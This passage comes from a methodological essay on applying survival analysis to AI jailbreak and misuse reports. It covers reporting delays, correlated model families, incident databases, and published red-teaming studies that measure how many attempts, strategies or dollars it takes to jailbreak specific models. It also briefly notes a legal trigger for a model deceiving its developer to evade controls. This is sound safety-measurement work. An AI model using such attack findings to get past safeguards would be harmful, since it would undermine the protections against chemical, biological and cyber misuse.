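Here 1 − p is the share of the population that will never have the event, and Sᵤ(t) is the survival function of everyone else, which eventually falls to zero. The height of the flat tail estimates 1 − p only if follow-up is sufficient, a condition Maller and Zhou introduced in the early 1990s. Observation must last at least as long as the longest time any susceptible subject takes to have the event. Otherwise we can't tell from the data whether the subjects without an event will never have one or just haven't had one yet.

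The data on the 12 models are far from meeting this condition. After day 75, the five remaining models were observed for a total of 700 model-days. Even if all five would eventually have a report, at a constant hazard with a median wait of three more years, the chance of seeing no reports in those 700 model-days would be about 64%. The flat tail is therefore consistent with slow models as well as immune ones.

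Mudunkotuwa and colleagues demonstrate a formal test on a leukaemia trial with 261 patients. The last event came at 4.6 years and the longest follow-up was 7.3 years, so the curve was flat for the final 980 days. The test counts the events in the 980 days before the last one. If events were frequent in that period and then stopped for an equally long time, the susceptible patients have probably run out. The trial passed because it had 19 such events and the test requires more than 9.41. A dataset with four reports can't pass, however long its curve stays flat.

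Passing this test would not be conclusive either. In simulations, *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) found that the test indicates sufficient follow-up too often, especially when follow-up is long. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging the plot by eye instead can overestimate the share who are cured.

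Adding young models won't make the later part of the curve more precise, because they contribute only to the early part. The later part requires longer follow-up, with older models monitored as closely as new ones. In one transplant study that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues examined, the full 1.6 years of follow-up gave little sign of a cured group. When they cut the data off at one year, where active monitoring had ended, the conclusion reversed. A jailbreak tracker would have the same problem if its staff searched hard for reports on new models and only occasionally for reports on old ones.

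The idea of being "cured" may also not suit models with safeguards, because someone can invent a new jailbreak that works on a model that has resisted all the known ones. Cancer patients in remission don't usually face a comparable risk. The models most likely never to have a report are those that people have stopped using, whatever their safeguards.

### Related models can fail together

All the intervals so far assume that the models are independent, meaning that a report on one gives no information about the others. This is a poor assumption for a family of models that share training data and safety training. If one jailbreak works on all five sizes of a model, Greenwood's formula counts the five reports as separate pieces of evidence, though together they may provide little more evidence than a single report.

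A correction from survey sampling shows how much this can matter. If n models come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between two members of a family in whether they have had a report by a given time, the effective number of independent models is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 40 models in families of five and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 40/3, or about 13. Confidence intervals should then be about 1.7 times as wide. If none of the 40 had a report, the 95% upper bound on the event probability would rise from 7% to about 20%. At a correlation of 1, all models in a family have the same outcome, so there are only eight independent observations. The 0.5 is invented, and a real study would have to estimate it from families in which some members had reports and others did not.

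A family-level bootstrap widens the intervals without needing a value for ρ. The analyst draws eight families with replacement from the eight in the data, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and includes every model in each drawn family. The analyst then computes the curve, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results at each horizon. Drawing individual models instead would break up the families and make the intervals falsely narrow again. With only eight families, the intervals will probably still be too narrow. If there are no reports, every resample gives a survival of 1, so the bootstrap fails in the same way as Greenwood's formula.

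A shared frailty model describes the dependence directly by giving each family its own multiplier Z, the frailty, so that each member's hazard is Z × h(t). The multipliers average 1 across families, and their variance θ measures how much families differ. A common choice for Z is a gamma distribution. With that choice, in a family of two with θ = 1, a model whose sibling had a report at a given age has twice the hazard of a model whose sibling passed that age without one. Estimating θ requires many families with several reports each, so early datasets will probably be too small for this method.

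Frailty can also explain a flattening curve. Fragile families have their reports early and drop out of the at-risk set, leaving the less fragile ones. If the hazard for an average family is a constant 1% a day and θ = 1, the hazard among models still at risk halves by day 100, even though no model has become harder to jailbreak.

Neither method covers a jailbreak that works across model families, such as the one somebody claimed in July 2026 worked on all major models. Such a jailbreak would produce reports on the same calendar date for models of different ages. Those reports would be spread along the curve and look like independent events. A dataset should therefore record the calendar date and the jailbreak involved as well as each model's age.

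## What has to be dated, and how far can a first report lag behind the first misuse?

The invented models so far have each had one release day and at most one report day, but a real model can have several of each. Suppose a developer lets a few hundred invited testers use a chat model from 1 March, opens it to everyone on 1 May and publishes its weights on 1 September. A user posts a screenshot of a jailbreak on 10 May. Researchers publish a universal jailbreak on 20 October, and on the following 15 January a newspaper reports that a fraud gang has been using the model.

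| Event | Days from preview | Days from general release | Days from open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed jailbreak | 70 | 9 | before the start |
| Universal jailbreak | 233 | 172 | 49 |
| Reported misuse | 320 | 259 | 136 |

The time to the first report could be anywhere from 9 to 320 days, depending on which dates a researcher chooses. Most of these choices are defensible, so the researcher should make them before looking at the reports.

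### Choosing the unit, the clock and the event

A model's name may refer to a file of weights, a dated version, or a service that runs the weights behind filters. A filter may block a jailbreak that works on the bare weights, so a report about a downloaded copy isn't evidence that the developer's own service failed. For models that only the developer runs, the service is the most practical unit, because outsiders often can't tell when the version has changed. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists silent provider updates among the common failures of deployed AI systems. Downloadable weights need a separate entry with its own start date.

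General release is usually the best time to start the clock, since most attackers can't reach a model before then. If a report appears during an invited preview, the model has its event before the clock starts and never enters the at-risk set. The study should report how many models it excludes for this reason, because they may have had the weakest safeguards.

Whether the event is a jailbreak or misuse also determines where to look for reports. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news stories and other documents about harm from AI. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to leave out proof-of-concept demonstrations unless they caused harm or nearly did. A search of the database will therefore find some misuse but miss nearly all published jailbreaks. A researcher has to collect those from papers, developers'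 announcements and trackers such as Promptfoo's.

Allegations enter the database without a ruling on whether they are true, but estimating a survival curve requires deciding whether each model has had an event. One solution is to record the dates of the claim, its reproduction by someone else and any confirmation by the developer. If a claim counts as an event only after it is reproduced, dating the event by the publication of the reproduction avoids bias in the latest months. Backdating it to the original claim would make those months look too safe, because claims still awaiting reproduction when the study ends would count as no event.

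Safeguard updates are the hardest to handle. If every update restarts the clock, a service with monthly updates can never contribute more than a month of survival, so the curve can't extend past a month. Restarting also loses reports. Suppose a researcher tells the developer about a jailbreak on day 40, the developer fixes it on day 60, and the researcher publishes on day 90. If observation of the old version ended with the fix, that version would be recorded as having no report. It is simpler to keep the service's clock running and record the date of each update. A fix that comes after the first report does not put the model back in the at-risk set, because the curve measures only the time to the first report. For open weights, an update changes little, since the developer can't alter copies that people have already downloaded.

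The following scheme covers these choices, along with the links between related models that the confidence intervals require.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Unit | the service under its public name; open weights as a separate entry |
| Start | first day anyone could use it without an invitation; preview date kept separately |
| Event level | claimed jailbreak, reproduced universal jailbreak, or confirmed misuse, with one curve for each |
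| Evidence | the source, who checked the claim, and whether the source names the model |
| Event dates | occurrence, detection, publication and entry into the dataset, each marked as exact, approximate or unknown |
| Updates | date of each announced safeguard change; the clock keeps running |
| End of observation | the last day on which someone searched for reports on this model, and why the search stopped |
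| Links | the model's family and the jailbreak involved |

The end of observation is easy to get wrong. If nobody has searched for reports on a model since March, observation ended in March, even if the researcher draws the curve in December.

### Occurrence, detection and publication

Suppose someone starts using a model for fraud on day 20 of its deployment, the developer's staff notice on day 75, and the developer publishes an account on day 140. The time to the first report is 140 days, and the reporting delay is 120 days. The fraud went undetected for the first 55 days of that delay, and the developer knew about it but hadn't published for the other 65. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, but the second would shrink only if the developer chose, or was required, to publish sooner.

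Detection can be slow even when nobody is hiding anything. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 documented public failures as silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. Many were ordinary faults, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy. People who misuse models have a reason to avoid notice, so misuse probably takes longer to detect.

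Reports also enter datasets some time after they are published. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the counts for past years keep changing. If a report is public but the researcher hasn't found it yet, the model appears to have had none. This delay matters even to someone who only wants to know when the first report appeared, not when the misuse began.

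### Silence is not safety

A model with unreported misuse goes into the data as right-censored, just like a model that nobody has misused. Suppose a researcher watches 100 models for a year. People misuse 60 of them, but only six of those cases ever become public. The Kaplan-Meier estimate at one year is then 0.94, while the true share of models without misuse is 0.40. Of the 94 models with no report, 54 have been misused.

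Here, 0.94 is a correct estimate of the probability of going a year without a *report*, but treating it as the probability of going a year without misuse would be an error.

The calculation assumes one case of misuse per model. Repeated misuse gives the public more chances to find out. If cases occur at random, and each has the same independent chance p of becoming public, the hazard of a first report is p times the hazard of misuse. The two survival functions are then related by

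S_report(t) = S_misuse(t)^p

With S_misuse = 0.40 and p = 0.1, the curve for first reports stands at 0.91 after a year, still far above 0.40.

Differences in p can also reverse a comparison between developers. Suppose another developer's models have a true survival of 0.80, but the developer investigates misuse and publishes half the cases it finds, so p = 0.5. The first-report curve for these models stands at 0.89, slightly below the 0.91 of the models that people misused far more often. A developer that publishes what it finds can therefore look worse than one that doesn't. Collecting more first reports wouldn't help, because they depend only on the product of p and the hazard of misuse. Separating the two requires outside information about how much misuse goes unreported.

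### How much goes unreported?

Nobody has a complete count of AI misuse to compare with public reports. The nearest substitute is data on self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these mandatory reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database, which depends mainly on press coverage.

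The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, and the state recorded zero to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123), so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the database series by two months, to allow for slow press coverage, raised the correlation only to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months produced a statistically significant correlation.

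Abraham and colleagues then applied the same rules to both series to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. (The paper counts 85 months in the overlap, though its stated dates of January 2019 to February 2025 span only 74.)

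Press coverage can make incidents seem more frequent when they have become rarer. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none. But in the database, the months after the suspension looked slightly worse than the months before, because the press was writing about Cruise.

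The comparison probably makes the database look worse than it is. Its 75 incidents come from several places, and some involve Tesla's driver-assistance system or a navigation app that sent drivers towards wildfires, so the two series don't count the same things. The state's records are also mostly minor bumps, which nobody would expect a press-based archive to list. But even if all 75 incidents were California collisions, the database would hold fewer than one in ten of the 793 collision reports in the state's data.

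Other industries show that far higher coverage is possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation authority. Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

AI companies rarely report incidents themselves. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AI Incident Database began collecting official responses from developers and deployers but received very few. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and matched 1,901 of them to the filings that US-listed companies must make to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. The company had reported the incident in a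 filing in only 33 of those cases (1.7%).

The 1.7% figure is too low as an estimate of all self-reporting. Filings have to cover what matters to investors, so a company may describe an incident on its blog but not in a filing, and the figure would miss it. The sample also excludes private companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The figure is good evidence that financial filings won't supply the dates for a survival curve, but much weaker evidence about what the main model developers disclose.

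A published case of misuse may be useless if nobody knows which model was involved. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that more than a third of the AI Incident Database's entries since 2023 involved an unknown developer. News stories about scams on social media name the platform, but seldom the tool that made the fake video. Allmendinger and colleagues found no company or other organisation named as provider or deployer in 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of malicious use (45%). The share with no named *model* is probably higher. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess the developer from the style of the output or from a product's popularity. That is the right rule for a survival study too, but under it every model that might have been involved stays in the at-risk set as if nothing had happened.

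### Adjusting for use and publicity

Abraham and colleagues also tried to separate changes in risk from changes in use and press attention. For self-driving cars, they divided incidents by miles driven. The database had 39 incidents for 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024, or 1.67 per million miles. Raw counts were flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. They take this as a sign that the incident counts reflect more driving rather than more dangerous driving. This is plausible, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so a flat rate would also fit the data.

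Deepfake use has no direct measure like miles driven for cars, so Abraham and colleagues used the stars that GitHub users had given to eight deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every 24 months. Their regression also included Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of publicity. When searches were one standard deviation higher, the expected number of incidents was 88% higher, though this could be chance (p = 0.121). After both adjustments, the shift to a higher level of incidents came in March 2022, whereas the raw counts surged only in 2023.

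The adjustment for deepfakes is less reliable than the one for cars. A star takes one click and may never lead to any use. A serious deepfake may also cause searches to rise, and adjusting for them would then remove some of the risk the analysis is supposed to measure. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the series, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown too. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk per use had really fallen.

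They conclude that no automatic procedure can determine the level of risk from the database alone, and that experts should interpret the data using what they know about deployment. As an example, they used the database's reports to identify Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. These are changes in how many cars were on the road, as the paper acknowledges, so the exercise doesn't show that experts could detect a change in risk. Someone studying first reports would have the same difficulty, even with good data on downloads or users instead of miles driven.

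### How long do reports take?

Estimates of the reporting delay vary widely. Abraham and colleagues give a mean of 170 days for self-driving cars, but a median of one day and a mean of 17 for deepfakes after 2021. For AI incidents of all kinds, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the date a database lists for an incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began. The middle half of these gaps ran from 5 to 485 days.

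Part of the difference comes from comparing means with medians. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve to the delays for self-driving cars, which assumes that the logarithms of the delays follow a bell curve. If its parameters refer to days, the median is only about 17 days, and a few very late reports raise the mean. The method, as described, also isn't limited to the first report on each incident, so later coverage of old crashes may have raised the average.

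The rules for dating incidents explain more of the gap. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event if they can find it, or else the date of the first known harm. If neither is known, an editor may use the date of a lawsuit, then the date of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of the main source. In the last two cases the recorded delay is zero or close to it, however long the real delay was. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a chart of reporting lag, which it defines as the gap between the incident date and the publication of the first report. If just over half of the incidents took their date from the first report, the median lag on such a chart would be zero, even if the rest had taken years to be reported.

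Allmendinger and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating gaps only where they knew when the harm began. They had that date for 1,036 of the 1,901 matched incidents, and for 4,276 of all 9,001. For the rest they relied on the date in the database. But when a source gave only the month or year in which harm began, they used the first day of that period, which can add up to a year to the gap. The database's date is also not always the day of the first public report. For misuse that someone tries to hide, 117 days is probably still a better guide than one day, whereas deepfakes that go viral are public from the moment they cause harm.

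The choice of date can change the order of events. When Allmendinger and colleagues used database dates instead of the dates harm began, 106 incidents moved from before a company filing to after it, so the company appeared to have warned of the risk beforehand. In a survival study, the same substitution could make misuse that began before a safeguard update appear to have begun after it.

### Correcting for reports that have not arrived

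The most recent misuse is always the most under-counted, because many of its reports are still to come. Correcting this requires an estimate of how long reports take. Suppose data collection ends on 31 March, and no report ever takes more than two months to arrive:

| Month of misuse | Reported the same month | One month later | Two months later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
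| February | 5 | 4 | not yet | 9 |
| March | 6 | not yet | not yet | 6 |

Judging by the totals, misuse appears to be falling. Of the 25 reports, 15 (60%) arrived in the same month as the misuse. That share is too high, because data collection ended before the slow reports for February and March arrived. An analyst who uses only completed delays will therefore underestimate how long reports take.

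The remedy is to compare reports only across months for which enough time has passed to observe a given delay. Of January's ten reports, seven, or 70%, arrived within one month. January and February together had 16 reports within one month, and nine of these, or 56%, arrived in the same month as the misuse. Multiplying 70% by 56% gives 39% as the share of all reports that arrive in the same month as the misuse. This is the Kaplan-Meier idea applied backwards, starting from the longest delay.

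Dividing each total by the share that should have arrived by now gives about 13 cases for February (9/0.70) and 15 for March (6/0.39). Misuse was therefore rising, from 10 to 13 to 15 cases a month. The March estimate is fragile, though, because one more report would raise it by about 2.5. This way of estimating recent events from incomplete reports is called nowcasting. Abraham and colleagues used a version of it for deepfakes and multiplied the latest month's count by up to five.

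A survival curve needs the same correction for each model. Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays*, treat the time to the event and the delay before its report as two separate waiting times. A model can have no report at age y for two reasons: nothing has happened yet, or something has happened and the report hasn't arrived. The probability of having no report is the sum of the two:

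Pr(no report by y) = S₁(y) + ∫₀ʸ f₁(t) S₂(y − t) dt

S₁ is the survival function for the event, f₁(t) is how likely the event is to occur at age t, and S₂(y − t) is the probability that its report takes longer than the time left until age y.

Suppose the hazard of misuse is a constant 5% a month, and the delay from misuse to public report averages four months, with a constant monthly chance of publication. After six months, 74% of models have had no misuse, and another 13% have had misuse that isn't public yet, so 87% have no report. An analyst who ignored the delay would estimate a hazard of 2.3% a month, less than half the true figure.

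Shikuri and Fujisawa fit both waiting times together. A model with a report contributes the probability of its event date and its delay to the likelihood, and a model without one contributes the sum in the formula. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the dataset grows, if the assumed shapes of the two waiting-time distributions are right and follow-up is long enough. The main weakness is short follow-up, because six months of data can't contain a seven-month delay. The number of long delays then has to come from the assumed shape or from another source.

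Their solution is to learn part of the statistical model from an older group with long follow-up and transfer it to the new one. For AI models, this could mean estimating delays from models released several years ago, but delays may change over time. In the deepfake data, incidents from before 2019 often had delays of several years, while the median after 2021 was one day. Some of that fall must be an artefact, because an incident from 2025 can't yet have a delay of several years, but press interest in deepfakes has surely grown as well.

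The method also assumes that, given each subject's known characteristics, the delay doesn't depend on how soon the misuse happened. More importantly, it assumes that every event is eventually reported, so it can correct for late reports but not for the nine cases in ten that never became public in the earlier example.

A cruder approach doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of delays. The researcher stops counting misuse on, say, 1 June, but keeps collecting reports about the period before June until 1 December. This captures every case reported within six months of the misuse, but loses six months of follow-up. The approach works less well when some delays are very long. In the data of Allmendinger and colleagues, a quarter of the gaps were longer than 485 days, so even a wait of sixteen months would miss about one case in four.

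### What reporting laws add

New laws require some reports, but they will add few dates to a public record. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, they have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline limits the delay between discovery and the report to the state, but misuse can still go undiscovered for any length of time.

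The definition is also narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) adds one trigger that requires no harm, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Neither a universal jailbreak on its own nor an ordinary fraud would qualify.

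The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. The definition, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. But providers of high-risk systems report these incidents to the authorities, not the public. The European Commission originally said this duty would start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

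Gomez and colleagues point out that requiring proof of harm works poorly for misuse. A developer may be the only witness when its model helps someone with a weapon, but it usually can't see what that person does next, so it can't supply the proof the law requires.

From 2027, California will publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents reported to it. This information can't date any particular model's first report, because it won't name models, but it could help to estimate p, the share of cases that become public. If the state counted 20 critical incidents in a year and a researcher could find only four of them in public sources, p would be about one fifth for incidents of that severity. It would probably be lower for less serious misuse, which attracts less press attention.

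## What have survival curves from controlled jailbreak tests shown?

In a controlled test, the researcher makes every attack and records every result, so every jailbreak is reported without delay. The published survival curves for jailbreaks come from such tests, and the subjects of these curves are usually harmful requests rather than models.

Topol ran the simplest of these tests, using three models small enough to run on a laptop and 60 requests, 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Each model received each request in the same words up to ten times, or until another AI model judged that a response gave real help.

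| Model | Requests that never succeeded | Survival after 5 attempts | Survival after 10 attempts | 95% interval after 10 attempts | Median attempts, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 of 60 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.79 to 0.95 | 2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 29 of 60 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.35 to 0.60 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56 of 60 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.83 to 0.97 | 6 |

The intervals here come from the log-log formula and assume that the 60 requests are independent.

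Phi-3 Mini is clearly the weakest of the three models. Log-rank tests against each of the others gave p-values below 0.0001, while Llama and Qwen did not differ significantly (p = 0.48). Topol also made nine comparisons between models within individual categories. On general harm, four of the 20 requests succeeded against Llama and none succeeded against Qwen (p = 0.037). This is weak evidence of a difference, because even if the models were equally robust, nine independent tests would give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time.

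### Why stopping after ten attempts does no harm

Every unsuccessful request in this test left observation after the tenth attempt, and none left earlier. The survivors of one attempt are therefore exactly the at-risk set for the next, and the factors in the Kaplan-Meier product cancel. For Phi-3 Mini, 34 of the 60 requests had not succeeded after five attempts, and 29 had not succeeded after ten:

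34/60 × 29/34 = 29/60 = 0.483

With a separate factor for each attempt, the Kaplan-Meier curve still equals the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so drawing it requires no special estimator. Greenwood's formula reduces to the ordinary variance of a proportion, Ŝ(1 − Ŝ)/n.

Topol lists as a limitation that censoring may depend on how hard a request is. This can't happen when every request has the same limit, fixed in advance, but it would if a tester gave up early on requests that looked hopeless. The curve would then be too low, because the easier requests still under test would be used to represent the abandoned ones.

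A fixed budget limits how far the curve extends. *Escaping Alignment* used far larger budgets and found that the end of a pooled curve eventually depends on the single hardest request, so results from ten attempts poorly predict what would happen after a thousand.

### A median of two attempts when 90% survive

The published medians of 2 and 6 attempts are wrong. The survival curves for Llama and Qwen never fall below 0.90, so neither reaches the 0.50 that defines a median. The published figures can only be medians among the requests that succeeded, so they wrongly leave out the requests that had not succeeded.

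Qwen's four successes fit this explanation. A request about illegal activities succeeded at attempt 4. The other three were about misinformation and had a median of 8 attempts, and one of them succeeded within the first five. If that one succeeded by attempt 4, the two middle values are 4 and 8, so the median for all four is 6.

Phi-3 Mini is the only model whose survival curve falls to one half. The curve was at 0.57 after five attempts and 0.48 after ten, so the true median is from 6 to 10 attempts, although the published figure is 2.

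Topol also found that Phi-3 Mini's hazard falls over the ten attempts, and suggests that the model's safeguards weaken during the first six. Differences between the requests are a simpler explanation, just as differences between model families can flatten a curve. Each attempt appears to have started in a fresh conversation, so the model had no memory of earlier refusals and a given request should have had the same chance of success every time. If half of the requests had a 40% chance of success per attempt and the other half had a 2% chance, the pooled hazard would fall from 21% at the first attempt to 5% at the sixth, because most of the easier requests would already have succeeded.

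The judge is another source of error. On 749 cases with human labels, it disagreed with the humans in 17.1% and was inconclusive in another 6.4%. Repeating a request gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, and a single false alarm ends the run. The false-alarm rate in the main test must have been far below 17.1%, because at that rate about 85% of requests would have been counted as successes within ten attempts. But a rate of only 0.7% per attempt could explain all four of Qwen's successes. Phi-3 Mini's 31 successes would require a rate of about 7%, so most of them are probably real.

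Each of these curves describes requests sent to a single model. At least one request succeeded against each of the three models, so a curve with models rather than requests as the subjects would already be at zero. Real attackers can also concentrate on whichever request works, so a model's survival depends much more on the requests it resists least than on the average request.

### Changing the strategy instead of repeating the request

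*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar and colleagues) tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search. Its 176 prompts covered 44 harmful tasks, each worded four ways. For each prompt, an automated attacker tried up to ten strategies, with up to ten conversation turns each, and stopped at the first success.

The study plots discovery curves, which are survival curves turned upside down. Their height is 1 − Ŝ(s), the share of prompts for which one of the first s strategies worked. The study gives separate success rates for prompts with and without tool names. Each group contains half of the prompts, so the average of the two rates is the curve's height after ten strategies.

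| Model | Prompts with a jailbreak within ten strategies | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 0.71 |

A small Qwen model had a survival of 0.93 in Topol's test, while the much larger one tested here had 0.15. This doesn't show that the larger model has worse safeguards, because the attacks, tasks and definitions of success differed. An attacker who adapts is far more effective than one who repeats the same sentence. Survival figures from separate tests are comparable only if the attacks were the same.

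The final heights leave out how soon the successes came. Talokar and colleagues therefore add up the heights of the discovery curve after each strategy, and call the total the restricted mean jailbreak discovery:

RMJD = (1 − Ŝ(1)) + (1 − Ŝ(2)) + … + (1 − Ŝ(10))

The RMJD is a version of the restricted mean that measures time lost instead of time survived. If the first strategy jailbreaks 60% of prompts and later strategies jailbreak no others, the RMJD is 6. If the same 60% are jailbroken only by the tenth strategy, it is 0.6. In the tests, Qwen3-Next had the highest RMJD and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, and the ranking of the models was consistent across budgets. The early strategies had most of the effect, since a separate score for how much of each harmful task the agent completed was only about 9% lower on average with five strategies than with ten.

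The confidence intervals around these curves are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 176 prompts were independent, although each task appears in four wordings. If the correlation between wordings of the same task were 0.5, the 176 prompts would give about as much information as 70 independent ones, and the intervals should be about 1.6 times as wide.

The comparison between languages handles differences between tasks better. It uses a Cox model, a standard regression for hazards, in which each task i has its own baseline:

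hᵢ(s) = hᵢ₀(s) × e^β

Here hᵢ₀(s) is the chance that strategy s succeeds on task i in English if all earlier ones failed, and e^β is the hazard ratio for another language. Each task has its own baseline, so a hard task is compared only with itself. For Qwen3-Next, the 95% interval for the hazard ratio in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74, so jailbreaks came more slowly than in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, the interval in Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08, so they came faster. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, and chance alone would produce about one, so some of the differences are probably real. But they don't support the common finding from chatbot studies that less widely used languages weaken safeguards.

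Talokar and colleagues looked at the Telugu conversations and found that the model often tried to help but used its tools badly, so the output didn't meet the attacker's aim. In a curve of successful jailbreaks, this is counted as survival, just like a refusal, so the Telugu result may not be due to safeguards. Errors by the judges are a smaller worry than in Topol's test. Compared with human labels, the judge that decided whether each step of the attack had succeeded had a precision of 0.99 (the share of its "yes" verdicts that were right) and a recall of 0.94 (the share of real successes it caught).

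### A bound for a single prompt

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) try to predict how long one particular prompt will stay safe, which a pooled curve can't show. They measure time by the number of responses the model generates to the prompt, and the event is the first unsafe response. Even an innocent request for a joke can produce a bigoted one if someone repeats it often enough.

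Unsafe responses may be so rare that a test never produces one. If the chance is one in a million per response, ten responses will almost certainly all be safe. Davidov and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound on the waiting time for each prompt, rather than estimating the full distribution of waiting times. The bounds are meant to be low enough that 90% of new prompts last at least as long as their bounds. Such a bound is much lower than the average wait. With a constant chance of 1 in 1,000 per response, the average wait is 1,000 responses, but a 90% bound is about 105.

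The method first trains a statistical model to predict waiting times from the text of the prompt. These predictions may be wrong, so the method checks them on a separate set of prompts. The budget is too small to test every prompt for as long as necessary, so each one is selected at random, with a probability that depends on how many responses its test would need. Each tested prompt gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of selection, the same idea as the weights in the Kaplan-Meier estimator. Finally, the method picks the highest bounds on waiting times for which the estimated share of prompts that fail before their bound is no more than 10%.

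The limits differ between prompts, so the raw share that survives would not be a valid estimate. The censoring does not bias the survival estimate once the analysis accounts for the prompt, because the method sets every limit before it generates any responses. A tester who kept going after a near miss would break this condition, since the length of observation would depend on how close the model was to failing.

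Davidov and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, using about 30 million responses to nearly 100,000 sentence openings. An automated classifier labeled each response as toxic or not. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget tested. Without the check, the predictions were too cautious. A simpler way of dividing the budget gave unreliable bounds when the budget was small.

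The 90% guarantee is an average over prompts drawn from the same source as the test set. It doesn't cover the unusual prompts an attacker deliberately looks for, so the method is more useful for accidents than for attacks. The guarantee also doesn't cover a hand-picked group of prompts with high bounds.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* applies survival analysis to models that change a correct answer under pressure. Its data cover 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models, with observation ending after eight turns of pressure. A sudden change in wording or subject between messages was associated with a much higher hazard of a wrong answer. Change that had built up over the whole conversation appeared to protect the model, and the study treats agreement between two kinds of regression as evidence that this effect is real. However, one of the regressions summarises each conversation as a whole.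 If that summary includes the total change, the effect could be an illusion, because only conversations that last can build up a large total. The same error made Academy Award winners seem to live longer. The other regression updates the total turn by turn, which should avoid the problem.

### Dollars as a clock

The cost of finding a jailbreak is another useful measure of survival, because attackers have limited money. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, published these costs for four flagship models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random and 500 assembled by an expert. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five domains.

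Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of about $58 and $278 for one. The expert's combinations produced 385 and 231. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated costs by domain are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
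| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Timm and colleagues describe the entries of "over $14,200" as right-censored. The cost estimate is roughly the price of testing one candidate jailbreak multiplied by the number of candidates an attacker would expect to try. If no candidate works, the estimated success rate is zero and the estimated cost is infinite, so the report uses the rule of three instead. With no successes among 1,000 candidates, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying that number by the price of a test gives the lower bound in dollars.

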